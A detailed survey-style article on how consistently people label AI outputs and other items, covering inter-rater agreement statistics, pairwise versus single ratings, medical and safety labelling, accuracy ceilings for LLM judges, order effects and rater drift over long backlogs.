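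Five raters judged each model's turn. They rated how closely its content matched the writer's on a scale of 1 to 5 and how well its style matched on a three-level scale, and marked whether it was a reasonable way to continue. The average Cohen's kappa between raters was 0.33, and all five agreed on about 25% of the data points. They agreed most on two kinds of control item: reworded copies of the writer's turn and turns picked at random.

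An average kappa over three such different scales is hard to interpret. Every real model scored above 80% for reasonableness, so "unreasonable" ratings were rare, which probably lowers kappa on that question. On the five-point scale, ordinary Cohen's kappa counts it as complete disagreement when one rater gives a 4 and the other a 5.

The instructions may also have caused some of the disagreement. A content score of 3 meant "neutral", but it was also the score for unreadable text and the highest score allowed for a turn that contained everything in the writer's version plus extra detail. Raters could also fail a turn on reasonableness for being too wordy. One rater failed a model that answered a car buyer with a remark about trucks and six questions, but a more patient rater could have passed it.

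In pilot studies, Subasic and colleagues also asked raters which of two turns was more reasonable. The raters struggled to rank two acceptable turns consistently, so the researchers switched to the yes/no question. They concluded that forced comparisons add noise and lower agreement, contrary to what many developers assume.

### Single scores against pairwise choices

Developers usually train reward models on choices between two replies, partly because earlier researchers thought people choose between replies more reliably than they score them. Dsouza and Kovatchev tested this in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025), using 720 items from a preference dataset published by Anthropic. Each item had two possible replies to the same conversation. Half the items concerned helpfulness and half harmlessness.

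The 33 raters were graduate students in computer science who had taken an hour's training. The researchers deliberately left "quality" undefined in the instructions. In one format, raters scored each reply from 1 to 5. In the other, they chose the better reply, or neither, and said whether it was a little or much better. Two raters labelled each item in both formats, at different times and in a different order. The researchers then subtracted one reply's score from the other's to get a preference they could compare with the direct choice.

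| Agreement between two raters | Single scores | Pairwise choice |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted kappa on the scores given | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Same preference | 54% | 59% |
| Same preference, or at least one rater had none | 86% | 81% |
| Weighted kappa on the preference | 0.38 | 0.40 |

Neither format has a clear advantage. In the pairwise format, the raters chose opposite replies on 19% of items. Each had no preference on about 20% of items, so both expressed a preference on between 60% and 80%. They agreed on 68% to 76% of those items, a fairer range to compare with studies that leave out ties.

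The researchers also report that kappa rises to 0.70 or more when they remove items on which the two raters' scores differed by three or four points. They take this as evidence that the remaining data is of high quality, but removing the worst disagreements would raise agreement in any dataset, even a carelessly labelled one.

Each rater's preferences in the two formats matched 60% of the time, with a kappa of 0.50. Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that the formats measure partly different things. That may be true, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the format from ordinary inconsistency, because no rater labelled the same item twice in the same format. Raters also agreed with themselves across formats more than they agreed with each other within a single format.

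The raters disagreed on largely different items in the two formats, and the researchers conclude that few items are ambiguous in every format. This is weak evidence, because two raters will often agree by chance on an item that would split a larger group evenly. An ambiguous item could therefore easily produce disagreement in one format and not in the other.

InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model, did much to popularize the pairwise format. Dsouza and Kovatchev recount that its raters judged several replies to a prompt at once, and the researchers turned the results into pairs. A set of k replies gives k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so one person's judgement of four replies became six comparisons, and a mistake about one reply could affect three of them.

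### Safety labels

Raters can agree much better when they have specific rules. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) tested how six models handled harmful requests in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. (Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its faults.) The 400 requests covered hate speech, dangerous instructions, political manipulation and cultural stereotypes. Two native speakers per language judged, yes or no, whether each reply was harmful, whether it was helpful and whether the model had understood the request.

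The definition of "harmful" depended on the type of request. A reply to a request for dangerous instructions counted as harmful if it gave steps that someone could act on, and a political reply counted as harmful if it invented statements by real politicians. The raters agreed on both the guidelines and the worked examples before they started. The table gives the share of 720 replies in each language on which they disagreed.

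| Label | English | Yoruba | Nigerian Pidgin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 4.4% | 2.5% | 4.7% |
| Helpful | 9.6% | 3.6% | 5.8% |
| Understood the request | 5.6% | 3.1% | 8.1% |

Cohen's kappa for these labels ranged from 0.64 to 0.98, depending on the model and language. A third person settled all 341 disagreements. Kappa was 1.00 throughout for a fourth label, whether the model had refused, but the raters hardly reached this agreement independently. A program had already flagged likely refusals by searching for phrases such as "cannot assist", and the raters then confirmed them.

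Agreement was no worse in Yoruba than in English, which Anyanwu and colleagues attribute to clear guidelines. The Yoruba replies may simply have been easier to label. Llama 3.1 8B's replies showed understanding of only 8% of the Yoruba requests, and some just repeated the prompt. Two raters will readily agree that such a reply is neither harmful nor helpful, so their agreement is weak evidence of how well they would agree on fluent Yoruba.

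Some of the kappas are also based on very few harmful replies. For Qwen3 32B in Yoruba, about 1% of the 120 replies were harmful and kappa was 0.66. A single disagreement could produce that kappa, if one rater flagged one reply as harmful and the other flagged that reply and a second one.

### Medical replies and factual accuracy

HealthBench is OpenAI's test of medical chatbots. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 labels in which 186 physicians said whether a reply met a given criterion. Nearly all of the 29,511 cases had two raters, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so two raters would agree about 65% of the time by chance. The raw agreement of 77.5% therefore gives a kappa of only about 0.36.

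Borgohain and Mariathas also quote a figure from the original HealthBench paper of 55% to 75% agreement between physicians. This is unlikely to be raw agreement, because physicians split on no more than about 30% of cases in any of the seven themes. It is closer to the physicians' macro-F1 scores, which ranged from 0.57 to 0.73. Macro-F1 measures agreement separately for "met" and "not met" and averages the two, so the rarer label counts as much as the common one. The mostly safe batch of replies described earlier has a macro-F1 of 0.62, although its raw agreement is 90%.

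*ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, uses macro-F1 for the same reason. It compared two groups of physicians on 5,750 model replies. The physicians found it hardest to agree on replies that were broadly plausible but left something important implicit, such as when a patient should seek emergency care.

Physicians also disagree more when the patient's question is missing information. In HealthBench, they disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the question was ambiguous or lacked context. They disagreed on 13.4% of cases where only the medicine was uncertain, almost the same as the 13.2% for cases with no uncertainty, presumably because physicians can agree that a reply should admit doubt even when they don't know the answer.

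Differences in how strict or lenient individual physicians were had little effect. Differences between physicians explained 2.4% of the variation in labels, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians reduced the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. The criterion explained another 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% includes real differences between good and bad replies as well as disagreement specific to each case, so Borgohain and Mariathas overstate this disagreement by treating the whole remainder as such. A 22.5% disagreement rate between two labels accounts for only about 62% of the variation in labels.

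In HealthBench, physicians disagreed more over criteria that called for a value judgement than over factual or procedural ones, but the wording of the criteria explained only about 1% of the disagreement. This only weakly supports the expectation that raters should agree more easily on factual questions, since they can look up the answer.

### Professional work

GDPval's 71% agreement comes from experts who ranked whole pieces of work. Patwardhan and colleagues note that these experts considered style, format and appearance as well as correctness. Two accountants could reasonably rank the same spreadsheets differently if one cares most about the totals and the other about the layout. The comparison also wasn't perfectly blind, because a model's writing style could reveal which model it was. Grok, for example, occasionally referred to itself by name.

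*MKA* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do professional tasks, has experts pass or fail each piece of work on a list of criteria. Three raters agreed on 99.8% of verdicts, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.996. If they worked independently and made mistakes equally often, each got about one verdict in a thousand wrong. Either the raters were remarkably careful or the criteria required almost no judgement.

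Writing such criteria also requires judgement. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), people independently wrote rubrics for the same questions. The rubrics averaged 10.7 criteria, with an average difference of 3.6 between two people's rubrics for the same question. When people scored answers, only 46.7% of pairs of scores were within ten percentage points. A fixed checklist can therefore produce high agreement because the people who wrote it have already decided points on which raters would have disagreed.

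Automated graders also benefit from narrower questions. *RubricsTree* (2026) compared an automated health evaluator's labels with those of six medical experts. Kappa between the evaluator and the experts rose from 0.43 to 0.79 when a tree of yes/no checks replaced a broad overall assessment.

| Task | Raters per item | Label | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday conversation (Subasic and colleagues) | 5 | 1–5, three levels, yes/no | Mean kappa 0.33 |
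| Chatbot replies scored singly (Dsouza and Kovatchev) | 2 | 1–5 | Weighted kappa 0.48 |
| Chatbot replies in pairs (Dsouza and Kovatchev) | 2 | A, B or neither | 59%, weighted kappa 0.40 |
| Harmful replies (Anyanwu and colleagues) | 2 | Yes/no | 95–98%, kappa 0.66–0.98 |
| Medical replies (Borgohain and Mariathas) | Usually 2 | Met/not met | 77.5%, kappa about 0.36 |
| Ranked professional work (Patwardhan and colleagues) | 3 | Preference | 71% |
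| Professional work by criterion (*MKA*) | 3 | Pass/fail | 99.8%, kappa 0.996 |

A yes/no label doesn't guarantee high agreement. HealthBench and *MKA* both use one, but their levels of agreement differ, possibly because of their criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models classify HealthBench's criteria, and the models labelled about 70% of them as involving a value judgement.

### The ceiling on measured accuracy

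Disagreement between raters limits how well any model can score against their labels. Suppose that half the replies in a set deserve a "yes" and half a "no". Two raters are each right 85% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.85² + 0.15² = 0.7225 + 0.0225 = 0.745

Suppose two raters each label 85% of items correctly and make their mistakes independently. If there are two possible labels, equally common, the raters agree on 74.5% of items, for a kappa of 0.49. A perfect judge would match either rater only 85% of the time, because it would disagree with the rater's mistakes. The same arithmetic applies to differences of taste. If 85% of people prefer the first of two replies, two people chosen at random agree 74.5% of the time, and a judge that always picks the more popular reply matches a random person 85% of the time.

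If A is the raters' agreement, the general formula for this ceiling is

ceiling = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

This assumes that every item is equally hard. If raters were instead unanimous on 49% of items and evenly divided on the other 51%, they would still agree 74.5% of the time. But no judge could match a random rater on more than half of the divided items, so the ceiling would also be 74.5%. For two labels, the true ceiling lies between A and the formula's value, depending on how much the disagreement is concentrated in a few items.

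*MKA* calls agreement between humans the "inter-human agreement ceiling", but it is the best score a grader could get for matching a single human only in the extreme case where raters are either unanimous or evenly split on every item. If ties are ignored, GDPval's 71% agreement between humans implies a ceiling between 71% and 82%. Its automated grader, at 66%, fell short of that ceiling by 5 to 16 percentage points. For HealthBench, the ceiling on matching a single physician is between 77.5% and 87%.

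Developers usually test a reward model by counting how often it gives the higher reward to the reply that a rater preferred. If the raters are right 85% of the time, a reward model that is right on 90% of pairs will score 78%, and one that is right on 80% will score 71%. The noisy labels shrink a ten-point difference to seven, so the developer needs more test pairs to detect it. A reward model that was always right would score 85%, and a score well above that would suggest that test labels had leaked into training or that the estimate of agreement was wrong.

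When raters disagree because they make independent mistakes, using their majority vote raises the highest agreement a judge can reach with the labels. A perfect judge would match the majority of three such raters about 94% of the time. Extra votes help much less on items where people are evenly split, and they don't correct mistakes that the raters share.

A good LLM judge can agree with people more often than people agree with each other. In the first example, the perfect judge matches each rater on 85% of items, while the raters match each other on 74.5%. On MT-Bench in 2023, LLM judges agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. Borgohain and Mariathas cite MedHELM, a more recent medical evaluation in which the intraclass correlation was 0.47 for a jury of language models and 0.43 between clinicians. They attribute the jury's slightly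 higher figure to its consistency and not to better judgement, but the two coefficients aren't enough to show whether that is right.

### Items that divide both people and models

In practice, disagreement is concentrated in some items, which lowers the ceiling towards the level of agreement between humans. In UPHELD, a yes/no LLM judge matched the raters' most common label 93% of the time when all five raters agreed, 80% when three or four agreed, and about 76% when only two did.

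*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* examined the same pattern with texts from 14 political science studies, none of which concerned the rating of AI outputs. Three doctoral students, 13 language models and 165 crowdworkers labelled texts using the same yes/no definitions. The students labelled 100 texts per study without training or discussion. Alpha among the students ranged from −0.02 for emotive rhetoric, where they agreed on 53% of labels, to 0.87 for negative campaigning, where they agreed on 99%.

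The models agreed more with the students in studies where the students agreed more with each other. In the seven studies with the highest human agreement, the students' average alpha was 0.61, and all but the weakest model had an alpha of 0.47 to 0.64 with them. In the other seven, the students' average was 0.28, and the same models had alphas of 0.29 to 0.44 with them. The crowdworkers agreed with the students less than the models did.

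To see which texts caused the trouble, the researchers set aside one student at a time and checked whether the other two agreed. In the more reliable studies, models matched that student on about 89% of the texts where the other two agreed and 66% of those where they split. In the less reliable studies, the figures were 81% and 65%. There were only two labels, so when two students split, the third had to side with one of them. The models therefore matched the two-to-one majority on about two-thirds of the disputed texts.

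Clearer rules resolved some of these disputes. In one study, researchers added sharper definitions and guidance on mixed cases, and agreement among the students rose from an alpha of about 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also agreed more with the students, although two small ones did worse with the longer instructions.

An LLM judge's overall score therefore depends heavily on how many disputed items are in the test. Developers can report separate scores for unanimous and disputed items, but they shouldn't drop the disputed ones. That would raise the score without improving the judge, and such items will still come up in use.

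### When a model can replace a rater

A ceiling helps developers interpret a judge's score, but they may also want to know whether the judge can replace a human rater. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a statistical test for this in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. The test requires at least three raters and 50 to 100 items.

Suppose that Ana, Ben and Chloe have labelled the same replies. The test sets Ana aside and compares her with the model, item by item, on how well each matches Ben and Chloe. If the model matches them at least as well as Ana does, it earns a point. If Ana matches them at least as well as the model does, she earns one, so in a tie they both do. The model beats Ana if a t-test shows that

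model's share of points > Ana's share of points − ε

where ε is an allowance for the cost and effort of hiring people. The test then does the same with Ben and with Chloe and corrects for making several comparisons. The model passes if it beats at least half of the raters, which here means two of the three.

If these raters are each right 85% of the time and make independent mistakes, a perfect judge earns a point on 99.7% of items and Ana on 89.2%. The test would show that the judge is better than Ana, whereas a simple match rate of 85% would not. But a model can also pass when it is slightly worse than the raters, because of ε, or when it makes the same mistakes as they do.

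Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets, and at least one model passed their test on nine of them. To compare judges, they also averaged each model's share of points over all the raters. This average is more informative than the number of raters a model beats, which can take only four values when there are three raters.

Large labelling projects often have different people label each item, and sometimes don't record who they were. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) describe a version of an earlier test for such projects. They say the earlier test requires the same raters on every item, and that 11 of their 20 datasets don't meet this condition.

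The new test repeatedly draws a random sample of items and takes several human labels, for example three, for each item. It calculates Krippendorff's alpha for these labels, replaces one label per item with the model's, and calculates alpha again. By default, the model passes if the test can show that the replacement increases disagreement, measured as 1 − alpha, by less than 10%. If the human alpha is 0.50, alpha must stay above 0.45 after the replacement. About 100 items are often enough for the test.

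This standard is relative to how well people agree with each other, so it can be much harder to meet on easy tasks. In a panel of two GDPval experts and the automated grader, average disagreement would be about 32%, compared with 29% for three experts. The grader would narrowly fail, with a relative increase of about 11%. *MKA*'s automated grader would fail by far more, even though it agreed with people 96.2% of the time, because adding it to a panel would raise disagreement thirteenfold, from 0.2% to about 2.6%. These are rough calculations from the published averages, not results of the test itself.

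Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with the default prompting method, and in 95 with the best of five methods for each model, though trying several methods gives a model more chances to pass by luck. Whether a model passed depended mainly on the task.

The researchers recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, because below that raters share little judgement for a model to preserve. A model can pass while consistently disagreeing with a minority of raters, because the test draws labels from the whole pool. Omar and colleagues suggest running the test separately for each group of people that a developer wants the model to represent.

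## How earlier items in a queue change the next label

The items a rater has just read can change how they judge the next one. A slightly rude chatbot reply may seem mild after a page of abuse but stand out after ten polite replies. When earlier items or questions change a label, researchers call this an order effect.

The rude reply is an example of contrast, in which the label moves away from the previous item. The label can also move towards the previous item, which is called assimilation. A rater who has just given a reply 2 out of 10 may start from that 2 when scoring the next one and not adjust far enough. Raters may also avoid giving the same verdict several times in a row, because they expect good and bad items to alternate more often than they do by chance. When one kind of item becomes rare, raters may widen that category to include milder cases.

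Most of the evidence comes from people who judged tweets, web pages, asylum claims, loan applications or coloured dots rather than AI outputs, so the size of the effects may be quite different for chatbot replies. One older study does cover a type of AI output, machine translations.

### Ratings of machine translations

*Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2017) analysed ratings of machine translations of Spanish news sentences into English. Crowdworkers used a 100-point slider to score how much of the meaning each translation kept. The sentences came in twelve sets of 100. At least 15 people rated each set, and they all saw its sentences in the same order.

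After each person's scores were rescaled to have the same average and spread, a translation scored 0.18 standard deviations higher when it followed a high-scoring translation than when it followed a low-scoring one. This shift toward the previous item's score is called assimilation. Averaging the scores of 15 people reduced the gap only to 0.12, because all 15 had seen the same translation beforehand.

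Some of this gap could be luck, because each translation had only one predecessor and good translations may have happened to follow good ones. Mathur and colleagues also ran a regression that controlled for quality, measured by the raters' average score. For reliable raters, each extra standard deviation in the previous score added 0.03 to the next, or about 0.07 between the top and bottom thirds. This estimate is probably too low, since the average score already includes any order effect that the raters shared. The real effect may well lie between the two estimates.

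Earlier items influenced reliable raters less as they worked through a set, with the effect falling from 0.044 in the first third to 0.015 in the last. Among raters whose work the organisers had rejected as poor, the effect was 0.19 and didn't decline.

An effect this small hardly changes a translation system's average score when the order is random, because each system's output follows good and bad translations about equally often. It matters more to anyone who trains a model on the individual scores. Mathur and colleagues also point out that an organiser could lower one system's score by always showing its output straight after a bad translation. The same could happen by accident in a chatbot evaluation if model B's reply always follows model A's.

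Yes/no labels showed the opposite pattern. In one task, people read about two events and said which had happened first. If a reasonably accurate rater had a 50% chance of giving a particular answer when their previous answer was different, they had about a 36% chance when it was the same. In another task, people judged whether one sentence followed from another, and the chance fell from 50% to about 46%. The type of label may determine the direction of the effect, but the tasks also differed in content, so this comparison can't show that it does.

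### Judges who avoid repeating a verdict

Professionals also tend to avoid making the same decision twice in a row. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, studied 150,357 decisions by 357 US asylum judges. Courts assign cases to judges at random, and the judges generally hear them in the order they were filed, so cases that follow a strong one should not be weaker on average.

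Overall, judges were 0.5 percentage points less likely to grant asylum if they had granted it in the previous case. Excluding judges who granted or refused nearly everything, the gap was 3.3 points for consecutive cases of the same legal type on the same day. After two grants in a row, judges were 5.5 points less likely to grant asylum than after two refusals. The average grant rate was 29%. The effect was about three times as large when consecutive applicants had the same nationality.

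In an experiment in India, bank loan officers reviewed old applications in random order, six at a time. When they were paid for every approval, whether or not the loan had turned out well, they were 8 percentage points less likely to approve an application straight after approving one. For officers who usually approved between 30% and 70% of applications, the gap was 23 points, but it shrank to about 5 points when their pay depended on accuracy. Baseball umpires in the same study were 1.5 points less likely to call a strike after calling one, and the effect more than doubled for pitches near the edge of the strike zone.

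These patterns could come from contrast or from an expectation that verdicts should alternate. Chen and colleagues favour the second explanation for the judges and loan officers because, once they accounted for the previous verdict, the strength of the previous case made no further difference. But they could measure that strength only roughly, and they don't rule out contrast.

A contractor who labels dozens of similar replies in quick succession, for pay that doesn't depend on accuracy, works under several of the conditions that made the effect larger. Borderline replies are probably affected most, as borderline pitches were.

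### When unsafe replies become rare

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. At first, half the dots came from the blue end of the range. For some students, that share then fell in steps to 6%, and these students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Students for whom the share stayed at half barely changed their answers.

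The effect appeared even when the researchers warned people that blue dots would become less common, or asked them to keep their answers consistent. Adding a $10 prize for each of the five most consistent people made it smaller but didn't eliminate it. When blue dots became more common instead, people's idea of blue narrowed.

Another of the experiments is closer to safety labelling. Eighty-four students acted as members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. At first, a third of the proposals were clearly unethical. For some students, that share later fell to about 4%, and they began to reject more of the ambiguous proposals. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it was a remedy for itching.

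If raters of AI outputs become stricter as unsafe replies become rarer, a model's improvement will look smaller than it is. Suppose 20% of an old model's replies are clearly unsafe and another 20% are borderline. Raters flag all the clearly unsafe replies and a quarter of the borderline ones, or 25% of the total. Only 5% of a new model's replies are clearly unsafe, and 20% are still borderline. Raters would flag 10% of the new replies by the old standard, but 15% if they now flag half the borderline ones. Agreement between raters may not reveal the change, because their standards could all shift together. Mixing some of the old model's replies into the new queue would help keep unsafe replies from becoming rare and show whether raters now judge the old replies more strictly.

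Feedback can reverse the effect. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which 51 people judged coloured dots while the share of blue ones fell from 50% to 10%. Without feedback, their idea of blue widened, as in earlier work. When the computer told them after every dot whether they were right, their idea of blue narrowed. Their ability to tell the colours apart stayed about the same, and only the point at which they said "blue" moved. The researchers suggest that when blue dots are rare, most mistakes are false alarms, so people learn from the feedback to say "blue" less often.

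If raters learn their results straight away on gold items, which an organisation has answered in advance to test them, they may become less likely to over-flag harmless replies but more likely to miss unsafe ones. However, the experiment gave feedback on every answer, and gold items usually make up only part of a queue. Early feedback may also have a lasting effect. In a second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes, people who did the session with feedback first showed no widening in the later session without it.

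### The order of questions and tweets

Raters often answer several questions about each item, as they did for Anyanwu and colleagues, and their answer to one may influence their answer to the next.

*Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment, published by some of the same researchers in 2022, in which raters labelled tweets for hate speech and offensive language. Raters marked 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when asked about hate speech first and 39.3% when asked about it second.

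In a 2023 paper, Kern and colleagues randomly assigned raters to five different layouts for labelling 3,000 tweets. Three raters labelled each tweet in each layout.

| Layout | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Separate screens, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Separate screens, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| Up to 50 tweets for hate speech, then the same tweets for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
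| Up to 50 tweets for offensive language, then the same tweets for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

With separate screens, asking about hate speech first made a difference of 1.4 points, compared with 7.3 in the earlier experiment. The paper reports the 1.4-point difference as statistically significant, but it is only about two standard errors even if every label is treated as independent, and labels from the same rater are not. The largest effect of question order was for offensive language in the last two layouts, where the share of tweets marked offensive was 4.6 points higher when raters answered that question first. Raters may have marked fewer tweets as offensive in the second pass because they were tired.

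The layout mattered more. The share of tweets that raters marked as offensive was about 7 percentage points lower when both labels were on one screen than when each had its own. Kern and colleagues suggest that some raters may have picked one label and moved on, or thought too hard about the difference between the two.

The researchers also compared each tweet's majority label across layouts. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech and 0.63 to 0.74 for offensive language. Those figures don't isolate the effect of layout, because two groups of three raters would often disagree even if they used the same layout. Models trained on labels from one layout were no better at predicting labels from that layout than labels from the others.

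In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) used the same dataset to study the order of the tweets. Each of the 908 raters labelled a batch of 50 tweets in random order. Raters were about 2.8 percentage points less likely to call the fiftieth tweet hateful than the first, and 4.5 points less likely to call it offensive. Because the order was random, differences between the tweets shouldn't account for the drop. Contrast, assimilation and fatigue are possible explanations, but Beck and colleagues can't separate them because all 15 raters of a batch saw the same order.

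The shared order also makes the decline less certain. The published standard errors match a calculation that treats all 44,550 labels as independent. But each tweet appeared in the same position for every rater, so each position had only 60 tweets. Slightly more of the hateful tweets may have been placed near the start by chance. In the extreme case where raters always agreed about a tweet, the standard errors would be nearly four times as large and neither decline would be statistically significant.

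### How a shared order can raise agreement

Giving every rater the same order can make an order effect look like reliability. Suppose that contrast lowers a score by 0.3 times the quality of the previous item:

score = quality − 0.3 × previous item's quality + noise

Quality has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and each rater's separate noise has a variance of 0.5. If an average reply follows one that is two points better than average, every rater who sees them in that order will mark the average reply down by 0.6. These raters will tend to agree on a score that is too low.

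The correlation between two raters is the variance they share divided by the total variance. With a random order that both raters follow, they share the effect of the previous item as well as the effect of quality:

(1 + 0.3²) / (1 + 0.3² + 0.5) = 1.09 / 1.59 ≈ 0.69

If each rater has a different random order, their previous items are usually unrelated, so they share only the effect of quality:

1 / 1.59 ≈ 0.63

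Without an order effect, the correlation would be 1/1.5, or about 0.67. Raters who see the items in the same order therefore agree more than raters unaffected by order.

| | Correlation between two raters | One rater's correlation with quality | Correlation of five raters' average with quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No order effect | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Different random orders | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
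| Same random order | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.92 |

A single rater's scores are equally accurate whether or not anyone else follows the same order. Sharing an order matters when the organisation averages several raters' scores, because averaging removes only the errors they don't share. Assimilation gives the same results, with +0.3 in place of −0.3, because the formula squares the number.

An organisation that switches from a shared order to separate ones can therefore expect agreement to fall slightly, even though its averaged labels will improve. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025), raters scored 1,000 Estonian texts in separate random orders, from 0 for objective to 100 for subjective. The first three raters' scores correlated at 0.53 to 0.63. In a later interview, one rater suspected that a run of subjective texts had made the next ones seem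 more objective, which would be a contrast effect.

Gailit and colleagues suggest that the different orders may explain some of the disagreement. Order probably explains only a little of it, unless its effect was much stronger than in the model, where it lowers the correlation by 0.04. The rater's comment is also a recollection, not a test.

### Shuffling, grouping and sorting the queue

Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each rater a separate random order, so that order effects become independent noise that averaging can reduce. The labelling software should also record the order, so that analysts can compare the labels an item received after a good reply with those it received after a bad one. This comparison is impossible if all raters share one order, because the item always follows the same reply. But shuffling doesn't remove the bias from an individual label, and it does little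 for a training set in which only one person labels each item.

Organisations sometimes group similar items into blocks, such as all the replies to medical questions, so that raters don't have to keep switching between rules. The asylum decisions suggest that grouping could make raters more reluctant to repeat a label, because judges avoided repeating a verdict most strongly when consecutive cases were alike. Organisations can also give each block a similar mix of likely safe and likely unsafe replies, in shuffled order, so that unsafe replies don't suddenly become rare. The exact number of unsafe replies should vary between blocks. If every block of fifty contained five, raters might learn to expect five and search for another after finding four.

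When raters answer several questions about a single item, whether to fix or vary the question order depends on how the organisation will use the labels. A fixed order makes it easier to compare this month's figures with last month's. Varying the order between raters prevents one arrangement from biasing every label, and Kern and colleagues recommend some variation.

A team that reviews live conversations may want to sort its queue by a risk score, so that people see the most dangerous replies first. This helps with urgent cases but makes measurement harder. Unsafe replies become rarer through the queue, as blue dots did in the experiments, so raters may judge later replies too strictly. They may also avoid extreme scores at the start. *Relevance Assessments for Web Search Evaluation* (Sakai, Tao and Zeng, 2022) describes a small 1988 experiment in which people rated documents for relevance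 on a seven-point scale. The raters avoided extreme scores early on, apparently to save them for later documents, and so underrated the most relevant documents when those came first.

Sorting can change agreement too. If a queue is perfectly sorted by quality, each item is close in quality to the one before. With the contrast in the model above, each score is about 0.7 times the item's quality, plus noise. This shrinks the differences between items but not the noise, so the correlation between raters falls to 0.49. With assimilation of the same strength, the correlation rises to 0.77. Agreement in a sorted queue therefore doesn't reliably predict agreement in a shuffled one.

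Sakai and colleagues ran a large test of sorting, using web pages rather than AI outputs. They hired 24 students to judge how relevant pages were to 160 search topics, and collected eight labels for each of 32,375 page-topic pairs. Four labels came from students who saw the pages sorted by likely relevance, based on how many search systems had ranked them highly, and four came from students who saw them in random order. Alpha was 0.423 for the sorted pages and 0.433 for those in random order, and the students took about the same time per page. These results show no sign of the large changes in agreement that the model predicts for a perfectly sorted queue, though the real sorting was imperfect and the students used only three levels of relevance. The students could also correct earlier labels, which may have reduced any tendency to hold back.

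The labels still differed in a way that agreement didn't show. When the researchers used them to rank the search systems, a ranking based on sorted pages could differ more from one based on shuffled pages than two rankings of the same kind usually differed from each other. Students who saw sorted pages tended to favour pages that many systems had ranked highly.

The same bias could mislead a developer who sorts chatbot replies by a risk model's score and then uses the labels to test that model. If a reply's position in the queue shifts raters' labels towards the model's scores, the model will seem more accurate than it is. A safer test would use a random sample of replies, shuffled separately for each rater, with the risk scores hidden.

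## Long backlogs: fatigue, drift and delay between raters

An order effect passes from one item to the next, but other changes build up over the weeks it takes to clear a long backlog. Raters get tired or bored and read less carefully. Each rater settles borderline cases alone, so two people who left training with the same idea of "condescending" may apply it differently a month later. Managers revise the rubric partway through. Unless someone schedules the work, one rater may reach an item weeks after another, when the raters' attention, their interpretation of the rubric or the rubric itself may have changed.

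Drift is a gradual change in how a rater applies the rubric. It can happen even when raters are well rested and paying full attention.

### Ten weeks of Setswana tweets

One unusually detailed record of a backlog comes from a project that labelled tweets, not AI outputs. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) analysed when each label was made in a set of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of South Africa and Botswana. Three students, all native speakers, first labelled 65 tweets in two training rounds and discussed their disagreements. Between 14 March and 24 May they labelled the rest in seven batches of 500, marking each tweet positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate.

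Free-marginal kappa was 0.92 in the first batch, 0.82 in the fourth, 0.64 in the fifth and 0.60 in the seventh. With five labels, this means raw agreement fell from about 94% to 68%. Kappa for the whole dataset was 0.76, which is "excellent" on the scale the researchers used, so a reader who saw only that figure would not know how far agreement had fallen in the last three batches.

The tweets don't seem to have caused the problem. Kappa was about 0.77 for the shortest tweets and 0.73 for the longest, and it was the same whether a language-identification program ranked Setswana as the most likely or second most likely language.

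Speed didn't predict agreement either. The median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch, but the biggest jump in speed came between the first and second batches, when agreement was stable. Raters also took about as long over tweets they agreed on as over tweets they didn't. Haste could still have done some harm. Raters disagree more over hard tweets, which take longer, and also when they label carelessly, which is quick, so the two effects may have cancelled out.

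The researchers then looked for raters who were repeating the same label without thinking. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4–1.5 in training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches, most consistently for two of the three students. Runs of five or more also became more common for those two from the fifth batch on.

Longer runs are weaker evidence of inattention than they seem, because they also depend on how often a rater uses each label. If labels come in random order and p_k is the share of label k, the average run is about

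1 / (1 − Σ p_k²)

The final dataset was roughly 15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, which gives an average run of 1.6 identical labels. A fully attentive rater who labelled 60% of tweets neutral, 25% negative and 15% positive would average 1.8. The longer runs could therefore mean that two students had started labelling more tweets neutral.

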